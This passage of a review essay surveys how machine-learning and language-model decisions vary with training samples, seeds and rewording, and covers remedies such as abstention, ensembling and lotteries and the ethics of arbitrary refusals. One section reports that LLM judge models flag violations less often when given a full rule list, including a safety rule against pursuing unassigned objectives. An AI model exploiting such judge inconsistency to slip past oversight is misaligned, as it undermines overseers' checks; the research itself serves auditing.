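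The differences between groups were much smaller than the individual rates, partly because opposite changes cancel out. Complaints in the style of older, college-educated or better-off people got slightly more generous remedies, but no gap in payment rates exceeded 0.5 percentage points. When Priest added 2,000 complaints from an earlier stage of the study, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high and low status with GPT-4o-mini. Some regulators might consider this relative shortfall of about 8% important.

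Style was not the main reason that decisions differed. Priest compared Jev's probabilities for two versions of the same complaint, each written by a different rewriting model. The average distance between them was 0.092 when the styles differed and 0.091 when the style was the same. A distance of 0.09 means that nine percentage points of probability moved from some remedies to others. So almost any rewording moved the result about as much as a change of apparent age or education did. Style effects common to both rewriting models accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in Jev's probability of payment.

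Some of the inconsistency occurs even when the wording stays the same. When Jev scored identical text again, its most likely remedy changed 2.5% of the time. When Priest repeated the test on another day, GPT-4o-mini gave a different remedy for identical text in 2.8% of cases. That figure includes changes between the two remedies without payment, so it can't be compared directly with the 3.8% in the table, but it is large enough that some of the 3.8% may come from running the model again. Auditors should always measure how often the output changes on identical text before they test changes in wording.

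### Did the rewriting preserve the facts?

To check whether the rewriting had changed the complaints' substance, Priest had two other language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare original complaints with their rewritten versions and flag any factual change that could reasonably affect the remedy. The models examined all 36 versions of 40 complaints. With the sample weighted to represent all complaints, Claude flagged 3.3% of the versions and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%.

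The two models rarely flagged the same versions. Both flagged the same estimated 1.8% of versions, and at least one flagged 13.2%. Their agreement was little better than chance (kappa = 0.16). As a check, Priest had given them complaints with deliberate changes to the facts, and each model caught at least 98% of these. But those changes were large, so the check doesn't show that either model can reliably find subtle ones. Human reviewers would have made the audit stronger.

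Even so, changed facts probably do not explain most of the inconsistency. Priest removed every version that either model had flagged or in which a dollar amount had changed. GPT-4o-mini's payment decisions differed for 4.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 5.0% before. If changed facts were the main cause, removing the suspect versions should have lowered the rate much more.

Comparing average success rates could have missed this inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues test agents with five rewordings of each task and divide the agents' accuracy on the rewordings by their accuracy on the originals. If an agent completed only tasks 1 to 50 of 100 in the original wording and only tasks 51 to 100 in the new wording, it would score a perfect 1, although the result of every task had changed. To detect such changes, auditors need to compare results case by case, as Priest does.

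### Rules that change the reading of other rules

Some tests keep the case the same and change the text around it. Developers use language models as *judges* to check whether another AI system's replies break a set of rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on 500 conversations and 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each judge assessed every rule twice, once on its own and once in the full list, and the researchers repeated every request five times to allow for random variation.

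In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI system replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given all 57 rules.

Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full list, and the rate was almost always lower. Many of the largest differences were for rules about style, such as being concise or warm. But the rate also fell for all six judges on a safety rule that forbids a model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given.

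Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's verdict on a whole set of rules with its verdicts on each rule separately. The two conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Part of this increase could come from the larger number of checks alone. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate checks, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one in 4% of conversations with two rules and 68% with 57. The rule-by-rule comparison is better evidence that the surrounding text matters, because it compares verdicts on the same rule, so the rate of disagreement does not grow with the number of checks.

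It is less clear that the other rules should not affect the verdict. Courts often read one part of a law in light of the rest, and a rule to be concise may reasonably mean something different beside a rule to be thorough. In another example from Liao and colleagues, an AI system told a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. One judge found that this advice encouraged illegal behaviour when it considered only the rule about such behaviour, but that it encouraged safety when it considered all the rules. Both readings are defensible. An auditor could show that a change of verdict is arbitrary by adding only rules that plainly do not apply to the conversation. If the verdict still changes, a sensible interpretation of the rules can't explain it.

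### Controls that change the relevant facts

Like retraining, these tests can't expose a system that always gives the same answer. A recruitment system that rejects everyone will pass all of them, as will a judge that never finds a violation. Each test therefore also needs a *positive control*, a change to the relevant facts that should alter the decision.

In Zhang and Chu's employment task, TF32 changed only two or three of the 4B model's 75,763 decisions, compared with more than 20 of 69,370 in the mortgage task. The low figure for employment is poor evidence of stability, because the model selected fewer than 0.1% of people in that task, although about 45% had jobs, and few scores were near the threshold.

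Priest made two versions of each of 200 complaints, with instructions to leave the wording and tone unchanged. One added a documented error by the bank and a financial loss. The other presented the problem as the customer's mistake or as something they had agreed to. GPT-4o-mini's payment rate was 91.5 percentage points higher for the first than for the second. Multiplying every dollar amount by ten in a third version raised the GPT models' payment rates by only 6 to 12 points.

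Across the three systems, the difference between the stronger and weaker complaints was 49 to 387 times the largest gap between groups, so the systems were not simply ignoring the text. But this ratio understates how much style matters to an individual, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a group gap. For GPT-4o-mini, the two sets of facts led to different payment decisions for at least 91.5% of complaints, while two styles did so for 3.8% of pairs. By that comparison, facts mattered about 24 times as much as style. The edits were also extreme, so the ratio would be smaller for the finer distinctions that decide many real complaints.

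A control should also check that the decision moves in the right direction. Privacy International's ChatGPT-written CVs left out the names of universities and employers, and one had a placeholder instead of a degree. Both platforms scored them higher than the real CVs, probably because they repeated words from the job description. On Talenteria, the ChatGPT-written technologist CV also received more consistent scores, with 4.57 on every attempt except one, which gave 4.4. An auditor who looked only at repeatability would have preferred the platform's assessment of the CV with less information about the applicant.

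## What to do when a prediction is inconsistent

Once an audit has found people whose predictions depend on the training sample, the seed or the choice among near-equal models, the institution has to decide how to treat them. It can decline to use the prediction, combine several models, train in a more stable way, adopt a fixed rule for disputed cases, or tell the decision-maker how much the score varies. (If a language model is sensitive to wording, rewriting every complaint in one style may seem an obvious remedy, but Priest found that results moved almost as much between two rewrites in the same style.)

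### Declining to predict

A classifier that sometimes declines to predict is called selective or abstaining. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines such a classifier's *coverage* as the share of cases for which it must give a prediction. Lower coverage lets the classifier avoid more of the hard cases.

Cooper and colleagues use self-consistency to decide when to abstain:

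1. Choose a minimum self-consistency, κ.
2. Train a model on each of 101 bootstrap resamples.
3. Classify the new person with every model, and calculate self-consistency from the votes.
4. If it is at least κ, return the majority's classification. Otherwise, abstain.

They set κ at 0.75 in their experiments, but say the right level depends on the task.

In a second version, *super ensembling*, each of the 101 models is an ensemble of 51 models that always returns its majority vote. The abstention rule then applies to those 101 votes. This requires 5,151 models, but majority votes are more consistent than the votes of single models, so the method abstains less often.

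The table combines the study's separate figures for each group. The errors after abstention cover only the cases that the method still predicted.

| Dataset and model | Error of single models | Simple version: set aside | Simple version: error | Super ensembling: set aside | Super ensembling: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Adult, random forests | 17% | 23% | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| Old Adult, logistic regression | 15% | 4% | 14% | 1% | 15% |
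| COMPAS, random forests | 37% | 54% | 24% | 11% | 32% |
| COMPAS, decision trees | 39% | 63% | 23% | 13% | 32% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 33% | 23% | 28% | 4% | 31% |

For random forests on Old Adult, the error was about 40% among the cases that the simple version set aside. If single models had the same error rate on those cases, they were wrong on roughly 10% of the rest, and voting lowered that by only about two percentage points. Most of the improvement from 17% to 8% therefore came from leaving out hard cases.

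Someone still has to decide the cases set aside. The simple version set aside about 18% more of the Old Adult cases than super ensembling did. If the two versions did equally well on the cases they both predicted, super ensembling got about 37% of those extra cases wrong. The simple version therefore produces fewer mistakes overall only if the people who decide those extra cases get less than about 37% of them wrong.

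Cooper and colleagues also prove that the option to abstain never lowers self-consistency, but this follows from their choice to count an abstention as agreeing with both classes. Suppose a lender repeats the whole procedure 101 times, and an applicant is approved 10 times, refused 10 times and sent to manual review 81 times. By their formula, self-consistency is 0.98. If manual review counts as a third outcome, two runs treat the applicant alike only 66% of the time. An auditor should use the 66% figure if review means a delay or a different standard.

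### Who decides the cases set aside?

The simple version made no prediction for 28% of men and 11% of women in Old Adult. Super ensembling reduced these figures to 5.4% and 2.0%. The gap shrank from 17 points to about 3, but men were still more than twice as likely as women to get no prediction. Cooper and colleagues argue that uneven abstention may be better than giving one group more arbitrary and less accurate predictions. That depends on how well the next decision-maker handles the cases without a prediction.

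In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) doubt that unaided people will do better. They cite research by Angelova and colleagues, who found that most human overrides of a model were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. A small minority of decision-makers outperformed the model, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance. This evidence is indirect, because people who override a prediction may judge differently from people who never see one.

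Abstention also means that applicants who are hard for the model to assess wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that if these applicants come disproportionately from a protected group, the practice may be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act. The lender would then have to show that abstention is a proportionate way to reduce errors, and that less discriminatory alternatives would not work. Their argument concerns abstention based on one model's uncertainty, but a self-consistency cut-off could have the same effect.

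*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reports that abstention based on a model's confidence disproportionately affects small subgroups. It proposes abstaining only when the evidence rules out every fixed prediction. When there is little evidence about a small subgroup, the method makes a prediction consistent with the larger groups to which the subgroup belongs. This should send fewer people to review merely because their subgroup is small, but the prediction may be wrong for them if they differ from the larger groups.

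### Why a majority vote cannot settle an even split

Combining models by majority vote gives everyone an answer and usually improves accuracy. But Cooper and colleagues point out that when 101 models split 51 to 50, training two more might have reversed the decision.

The table shows how often two separately built ensembles would make the same prediction for one person, assuming every model is drawn independently from the same learning process.

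| Share of all possible models that predict the positive class | Two single models agree | Two ensembles of 101 agree | Two ensembles of 1,001 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 50% | 55% | 82% |
| 55% | 50.5% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 52% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Adding models to an ensemble does not help if they split exactly evenly. If there is a slight majority, such as 52–48, a large enough ensemble will nearly always return the same answer, so the decision no longer depends on which models the developer happened to train. It still depends on a narrow majority, which could change with the original dataset, since every resample is drawn from it. With different records, the split might have been 48–52, and a large ensemble would have returned the opposite answer just as consistently.

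An auditor can check an ensemble by building a second one with new resamples and seeds, then counting the people the two classify differently. To include variation from the data, the auditor can randomly split the training records in half and build an ensemble from each half. This will probably overstate the disagreement, because each ensemble learns from only half the records.

### When separately trained models must agree

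Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* that some separately trained models must give similar scores. Their proof uses the fact that averaging two conflicting scores reduces the average squared error. Suppose a borrower repays, so the correct score is 1, and two models give 0.4 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The average score, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.16, which is 0.04 lower. This reduction is always a quarter of the squared difference between the two scores.

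If two models disagreed a lot, averaging them would produce a much better model. Two neural networks of the same size can be combined into one network twice as large that computes their average. So if doubling the size of the best network barely reduces its error, two networks of the original size that are both close to the best can't disagree much.

The same reasoning applies to *stacking*, which uses linear regression to choose how much weight each model in an ensemble gets. If Rₖ is the expected mean squared error of a stack of k models, then for two separately built stacks

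average squared difference in scores ≤ 4(Rₖ − R₂ₖ).

Eaton and colleagues suggest a practical test in which a developer keeps doubling the number of models, measures the error on data held back from training, and stops when the error levels off. They also prove that no constant smaller than 4 would work in every case.

The guarantee can be weak even when the error seems to have levelled off. If doubling the stack reduces the error from 0.200 to 0.199, the average squared difference is at most 0.004, which allows a typical difference of about 0.06 between two scores. To guarantee a typical difference of at most 0.01, doubling must reduce the error by no more than 0.000025, and few developers have enough data to measure such a small change.

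The result also concerns scores averaged over everyone, so a person near the threshold may still get different decisions. For stacking, it assumes the developer can find the best weights for the whole population, which may not be possible with a small sample. For neural networks, it assumes training comes close to the best possible network of that size, and the guarantee is weaker if it doesn't. This may be why the networks in Miller and Blume's simulation varied so much when trained on 500 cases.

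Agreement of this kind doesn't require accuracy. Eaton and colleagues describe a case in which nearly all the available models are useless and one rare model is perfect. Adding models to a stack hardly changes its error until the stack is large enough that it is likely to include the rare model. Stacks smaller than that will agree closely even when built separately, although all of them predict badly.

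### Training for stability

Training on more data is the most straightforward way to make predictions more consistent, at least when the variation comes from the training sample. If more data isn't available, a simpler model may help. On both COMPAS and Old Adult, logistic regression was more consistent than random forests and also more accurate. A more complex model would be easier to justify on data where it was clearly more accurate.

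A developer who wants a neural network can add a penalty for instability to its training. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau first train 200 networks on bootstrap resamples. They then train a final network to minimise

ordinary training loss + λ × average |log f_b(x) − log f(x)|,

where f(x) is the final network's risk for a patient and f_b(x) is the risk from one of the bootstrap networks. The average covers all patients and a random selection of 100 bootstrap networks. A larger λ gives stability more weight relative to fitting the training data.

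The table shows the mean absolute difference between a network's predictions and the median prediction of the bootstrap networks. The Framingham data concern heart disease, and the SUPPORT data concern seriously ill hospital patients.

| Data | Ordinary network | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| GUSTO-I | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| Framingham | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| SUPPORT | 0.092 | 0.071 |

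AUC did not change substantively, though that is only limited reassurance about the accuracy of the predicted risks.

These figures also measure closeness to one particular set of bootstrap networks, which is what the penalty was designed to improve. A stronger test would repeat the whole procedure on new samples and compare the final networks with one another. The ordinary networks may also have been a poor baseline. Matijevic and Yau count a prediction as significantly deviant if fewer than 5% of the bootstrap networks are as far from the median. If the ordinary network were a typical draw from the same process, about 5% of its predictions would be deviant on average, but in GUSTO-I 87% were. It probably differed systematically from the bootstrap networks, and the penalty may have corrected that difference as well as reducing random variation.

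An ordinary ensemble of the 200 networks was even more stable and needed about the same amount of computing. Matijevic and Yau prefer the single network because it is easier to explain. In the Framingham ensemble, some networks ranked blood pressure as the most important feature and others ranked it near the bottom, so a doctor could not easily tell a patient what the prediction was based on.

### Giving each person the lowest risk

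In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo propose a *lowest-risk policy* for developers who have several defensible models and no good reason to prefer one. Each person leaving prison gets the lowest score that any of the 78 near-equal models assigns, so the policy predicts reoffending only when all 78 models do.

The next table compares the policy with single scoring rules, averaged over ten runs, and with RisCanvi, the tool in use. The numbers of people are calculated from the published rates for the 1,881 releases in the test set, about 545 of which were followed by reoffending.

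| | Single scoring rules | Lowest-risk policy | RisCanvi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 43.0% (574 people) | 27.8% (371) | 5.2% (about 70) |
| Reoffenders missed | 17.0% (93 people) | 31.1% (170) | 84.3% (460) |

Compared with a single rule, the lowest-risk policy wrongly flagged about 203 fewer people but missed about 77 more reoffenders. It is the better choice only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this harm to public safety, but note that the policy still misses far fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi does. They defend the policy with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, since overestimating the risk harms the person assessed. That principle suits decisions about punishment, but if the same scores determined who got help,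 the policy would deny help to everyone whose prediction was inconsistent.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody will reoffend would also be 71% accurate. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders classified correctly, rose only from 70.0% to 70.6%. In Singh and Castillo's comparison, the lowest-risk policy had higher balanced accuracy than combining the models' votes or picking a model at random for each person. Picking at random also keeps the predictions arbitrary, whereas the policy always gives the same answer for a given set of models.

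Part of the policy's success may come from the training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the researchers could include only people who had already reoffended, because the others might still reoffend within the five-year period. About 55% of the training cases were therefore reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test cases. Models trained on these data would tend to overestimate risk, so any rule that lowered the scores would probably help. Singh and Castillo give this as one reason for the result, and argue that any tool built from recent releases will have the same problem. But a single scoring rule with a higher threshold might do about as well.

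The policy's outcomes also depend on which models are in the set. Adding a model can lower a person's minimum score but never raise it, so a wide enough search for models could clear almost anyone near the threshold. An institution that adopts the policy should fix the set of models, and the accuracy required for inclusion, before scoring anyone.

### Lotteries for scarce goods

When places, loans or jobs are limited, institutions must turn away some people with good claims to them. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that institutions should often make these decisions partly at random. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a lottery respects the losers' claims by giving them a chance. It adds that when many institutions consistently choose the same people, they never learn how the others would have done.

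A lottery deliberately makes outcomes less consistent, but the institution can state the odds in advance, which it can't do with the accidental randomness of training. Suppose 20 applicants with similar claims compete for four places. A lottery gives each a one-in-five chance. If the developer trains a single model instead, one applicant might have had a 60% chance of selection before training and another a 2% chance, and nobody would know. If many institutions used that model, they would also all reject the same applicants, which is the uniform exclusion that Creel and Hellman describe.

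The argument for a lottery is weaker when some applicants would clearly benefit more than others, because the lottery may pass them over. The argument also doesn't extend easily to punishment. A court has no fixed number of detentions to hand out, so it can resolve doubt by releasing everyone in the disputed group.

### Showing a range instead of a single score

An institution can also keep the prediction and tell the decision-maker how much it varies. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend reporting this for clinical models. In one of their examples, a model developed on 500 heart-attack patients estimates one patient's risk of death at 24%, with a 95% range from 8% to 58%. A doctor who sees only the 24% can't tell that the model is nearly uninformative about this patient.

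Reporting a range of plausible risks doesn't make the prediction more consistent, and it may not change the decision. If a patient wants treatment whenever the risk is above some threshold, the best choice for now depends on the average of the plausible risks, not on their spread. The spread helps show whether a further test is worthwhile. If 40% of the plausible risks are above the threshold and 60% are below it, more information could easily change the decision.

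However, averaging can change a decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted model gives a risk of 5.1%, but the average over bootstrap models is 4.7%, so he would decide against the biopsy. Riley and colleagues consider the average more accurate because it accounts for the model's uncertainty. Since both figures are so close to his threshold, he would lose little by choosing either option.

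Researchers disagree about whether patients should see the range. Riley and colleagues consulted members of patient groups, who generally wanted to see it, and one said that telling patients about a model's uncertainty was "ethically mandatory". Critics reply that a 30% risk already expresses uncertainty about what will happen, and that a range around it may confuse or worry people, or reduce their trust in the doctor. Riley and colleagues accept that doctors should not present the range by default. The case for showing it to doctors and regulators is stronger, since they have to judge whether the model is fit to use.

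Sargeant and colleagues propose a simpler signal, a yellow flag beside uncertain predictions. They consider this legally safer than abstention because everyone stays in the same process and the decision-maker still sees the prediction. But they do not claim that it improves decisions. A loan officer may ignore the flag, or treat it as a reason to refuse an applicant whom the model would have accepted. If flags are more common in one group, that group will receive more of these refusals. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly required written warnings with COMPAS reports, but Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges much more sceptical.

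To warn of arbitrariness, the institution also needs to base the flag on the retrained models. Sargeant and colleagues base it on one model's score, treating 0.5 as the most uncertain. Someone who scores 0.9 on the deployed model might therefore get no flag, even if most retrained models would score that person below 0.5.

### One pool of cases, two costs

Suppose a prison service's near-equal models disagree about 100 people due for release, 40 of whom will reoffend. The service uses the predictions to decide who is placed under strict supervision and who is offered support. For supervision, it counts an unnecessary restriction as 3 units of harm and a missed reoffender as 1. For support, it counts an unnecessary offer as 1 and a missed reoffender as 3. The table uses invented figures and leaves out the cost of employing reviewers.

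| Response | Wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Harm, supervision | Harm, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Random model for each person | 22 | 22 | 88 | 88 |
| Lowest risk (flags nobody) | 0 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Highest risk (flags everyone) | 60 | 0 | 180 | 60 |
| Staff review | 15 | 10 | 55 | 45 |

For supervision, the lowest-risk policy does the least harm. Staff review leads to fewer mistakes, 25 instead of 40, but too many of them are the more harmful kind, so it would be the worse choice even if it were free. For support, review is best if it costs less than 15 units for the whole group. Otherwise, the service should offer support to everyone whose prediction is in dispute.

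The costs also imply different decision thresholds, 0.75 for supervision and 0.25 for support. If the service applied these thresholds to the models' scores, the models would disagree about different people for supervision than for support. The service should therefore set the threshold for each decision before identifying the disputed cases and comparing the responses again.

If the service had only 40 support places for these 100 people, assigning them by majority vote would reach 20 people who would otherwise reoffend, while a lottery would reach 16 on average. The service would have to decide whether giving all 100 an equal chance is worth reaching an average of four fewer of the people who most need support.

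## When arbitrary predictions wrong people

An institution that finds inconsistent predictions may still doubt that it owes anything to the people affected. Suppose half of the models a lender could train would approve an applicant and half would refuse. The lender trains one model, confirms that it is as accurate as any alternative, and refuses the applicant based on its prediction. Scholars disagree about whether the lender has wronged this person.

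### A loan decided by a coin flip

Black and colleagues think the lender needs to justify denying a loan, and cannot do so by citing accuracy when an equally accurate model would have approved it. They do not claim that the applicant has a right to the loan. They argue that choosing a model by accuracy does not entitle anyone to a particular prediction or require anyone to receive one.

The lender can fairly defend picking one model, because it had to use some model and any model would have refused somebody, perhaps another applicant with an equally good claim. But this doesn't explain why the lender let this applicant's loan depend on the pick, when retraining would have exposed that dependence and a loan officer could have looked at the case.

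Black and colleagues distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody considered or perhaps even noticed, from a random one, which somebody deliberately left to chance. They want developers to write down what a model must achieve besides accuracy, and why. A lender might require near-equal true positive rates across groups and allow only features from recent banking activity. If several models qualify, the developer should choose how to combine them or select among them, and record the reasons for that too.

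Sometimes an extra requirement will settle the applicant's case, giving the lender a real reason for its decision. If it doesn't, and the lender picks one of the qualifying models at random, the applicant still has an even chance of refusal. The lender can then tell the applicant honestly how it made the decision, but can't give a reason for the outcome.

Creel and Hellman argue that the lender has not wronged the applicant. They consider three things the applicant might mean by calling the decision "arbitrary". If it means unpredictable, the applicant has a claim only where the lender promised to use certain criteria or invited people to rely on them. If it means that the decision followed no rule, the complaint fails, because an algorithm is a rule. The most plausible meaning is that the lender's method serves the lender's own aims badly. The applicant would then be claiming that the lender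 owes applicants a duty to pursue its own profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. A refusal based on race does wrong the applicant, but because it is discriminatory, not because it is arbitrary.

This argument doesn't fully answer the coin-flip case. The lender's model serves the lender's aims as well as any other model would, so it isn't arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense. The applicant complains that neither those aims nor any other reason settled the decision. Creel and Hellman could answer that a lender with no duty to have good reasons has no duty to have a tie-breaking reason either.

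Even a private lender may owe the applicant more than this. Creel and Hellman accept that people should consider the interests of those their actions affect. A loan can matter a great deal to an applicant, and retraining a small model 100 times takes little computing. A lender that could easily find out whether a refusal depends on chance, but doesn't check, may be failing to take the applicant's interests seriously. On this view, the wrong is carelessness, and it is more serious when more is at stake and checking is easier.

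The argument is even weaker for courts, although Creel and Hellman think it extends beyond jobs and loans. It relies on the lender's freedom to pursue its own aims, which a court doesn't have. A judge who detains someone like Individual 2 needs a reason that the defendant and the public can accept, and the chance makeup of a training sample doesn't provide one.

### One refusal or ten

Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem begins when the same system shuts a person out of a large share of jobs or loans. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule provides none. Even a rule that works well for the employers or lenders who use it may not justify the exclusion if the harm is great enough.

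Arbitrary refusals do more harm when many lenders use the same model. If an applicant has an even chance of being refused by any one model, and ten lenders each train their own independently, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in 1,000. If all ten use the same model, the chance is one in two, which is far worse for somebody who needs only one loan.

It is harder to say who commits the wrong. In Creel and Hellman's view, a single lender could use the model without wronging anyone if no other lender used it, and each lender that shares the model does the same thing. Responsibility may lie with those who can change the whole market, and Creel and Hellman suggest that states break up algorithmic monopolies. Black and colleagues also object that US credit laws seem to guard against arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant can go elsewhere.

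When lenders make their individual predictions more stable, they can become more likely to all refuse the same applicant. Suppose 45% of all possible models would approve an applicant. If ten lenders each use one independently trained model, the chance that all of them refuse is about 0.25%. If each lender instead takes the majority vote of 1,001 such models to stabilize its predictions, the chance is over 99%. This can happen even if the lenders use different vendors, as long as their learning processes and data are similar.

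The same evidence can therefore look like a fault or a safeguard. Black and colleagues discuss a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three US credit bureaus. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale took this as a sign of arbitrary assessment. But it may also mean that a person whom one bureau scores badly can still get credit through another. (Some of the gap may simply reflect different records at each bureau.)

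Black and colleagues recommend majority voting for governments, which have a special legal duty to be consistent. For private lenders and employers, they suggest that each might choose its own model at random from those that qualify. This seems broadly right, because a borrower can apply to several lenders, while a defendant faces one court and isn't helped by other courts using different models. Better still, lenders could differ for reasons they can defend, such as different data or a different tolerance for risk, so that each is consistent but they don't all refuse the same people.

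### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence on repeated rejection comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

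The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. Bommasani and colleagues say that employers usually reject the rest without human review, although the researchers could not observe the final decisions. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so different employers' models often scored the same person on the same results.

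Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the average rate, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues instead calculated a baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and still found significantly more repeated rejection than chance would produce. However, only 522 applicants made exactly ten applications, so the 4% figure represents about 20 people.

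Finding more repeated rejections than chance would produce doesn't show that a shared vendor caused them. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, with a 20% chance of rejection at each employer, and half are weak, with a 64% chance. The average is still 42%, but 8.5% of applicants would be rejected by all four employers even if the employers decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't separate this explanation from the effect of a shared vendor.

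They do compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were repeatedly rejected about as often as they would be if each company had decided independently. But the applications were designed to be about equally appealing, so several employers had little reason to reject the same fictional person. Real applicants differ much more, so the contrast is weaker evidence against the shared vendor than it appears.

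Bommasani and colleagues also asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the company's models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. No one in the sample was rejected by every model, but people don't apply to 495 jobs. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions connected to their real choices by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

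None of this measures arbitrariness, because Bommasani and colleagues did not retrain the models. The people whom every model rejected might have been rejected under any training sample, or a different choice of 50 employees might have changed many of their results. With so few positive examples, the second possibility is worth testing by retraining the models on resampled sets of employees.

The study also found racial disparities that did not appear in the pooled figures. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants' applications and 58.3% of white applicants', a gap too small to meet the usual US threshold for investigation. When positions were examined separately, about 11% met that threshold for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. These disparities are in outcomes, not consistency, so they aren't evidence of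 systematic arbitrariness, but they do show that an auditor should examine each position separately.

### Does an arbitrary score change the decision?

If a person makes the final decision, an arbitrary score may not affect it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective US university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models of the same type to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models had similar AUCs (0.87 and 0.88 on one validation set), and each scored every applicant from 1 to 10.

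For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores the admissions officers would see. The officers did not know which model had produced the score. The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants (73%), and for these applicants chance determined whether the officers saw the higher or lower score.

Seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the experiment found no clear effect. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of 1.1 points, which the experiment can't rule out, would raise an applicant's chance by more than a quarter.

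If officers simply followed the score, the effect should grow steadily with the gap between the two scores, but it did not. Among applicants whose scores differed by three points, the published rates imply that 4.0% were admitted when officers saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one. Among those whose scores differed by five, the figures were 0.4% and 4.7%, but these rest on only about a dozen admissions. (The published breakdown reverses the sign of the effect where the first model gave the higher score, so these comparisons use the admission rates instead.) Lee and colleagues reasonably see no consistent pattern, though the three-point result is strong enough to test again.

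The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and other material, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. No score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers gave the scores little weight or sensibly ignored modest differences. They also cite research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores did lead to longer sentences. An institution therefore can't assume that human review will keep arbitrary scores from affecting decisions. Where software rejects everyone below a cut-off, arbitrariness in the scores directly affects who is rejected.

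### What the public thinks

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 US adults about conflicting models. Each person considered one of eight uses, from tumour detection and tax audits to airline seat upgrades. Participants rated the fairness of a model, learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first, and rated the fairness again.

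On average, the ratings did not change significantly. Participants were more inclined to think the outcomes might be unfair than to think using the model was inappropriate. This somewhat supports both philosophical positions, since people can object to how an institution handles a disputed case without rejecting the model altogether.

Participants had much clearer views about remedies. Meyer and colleagues asked them to choose between pairs of options for handling cases where the models disagreed. The options included a human expert, a more complex model, a fixed default, a random choice and keeping the first model's answer. People preferred the human expert and liked the random choice least. They also strongly opposed keeping the first model's answer, which is what a lender does when it trains one model and never checks whether others would disagree.

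The survey's wording may have favoured the expert, because it described a good model as one that usually agrees with human experts and so made the expert the standard of correctness. Participants might have answered differently if they had known how often experts disagree with each other. The result is also weak evidence against Creel and Hellman's case for randomization, because that case concerns people whom many institutions exclude at once. A random choice may seem careless in a single tax audit but fairer when the alternative is refusal by every lender.

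### What the law requires

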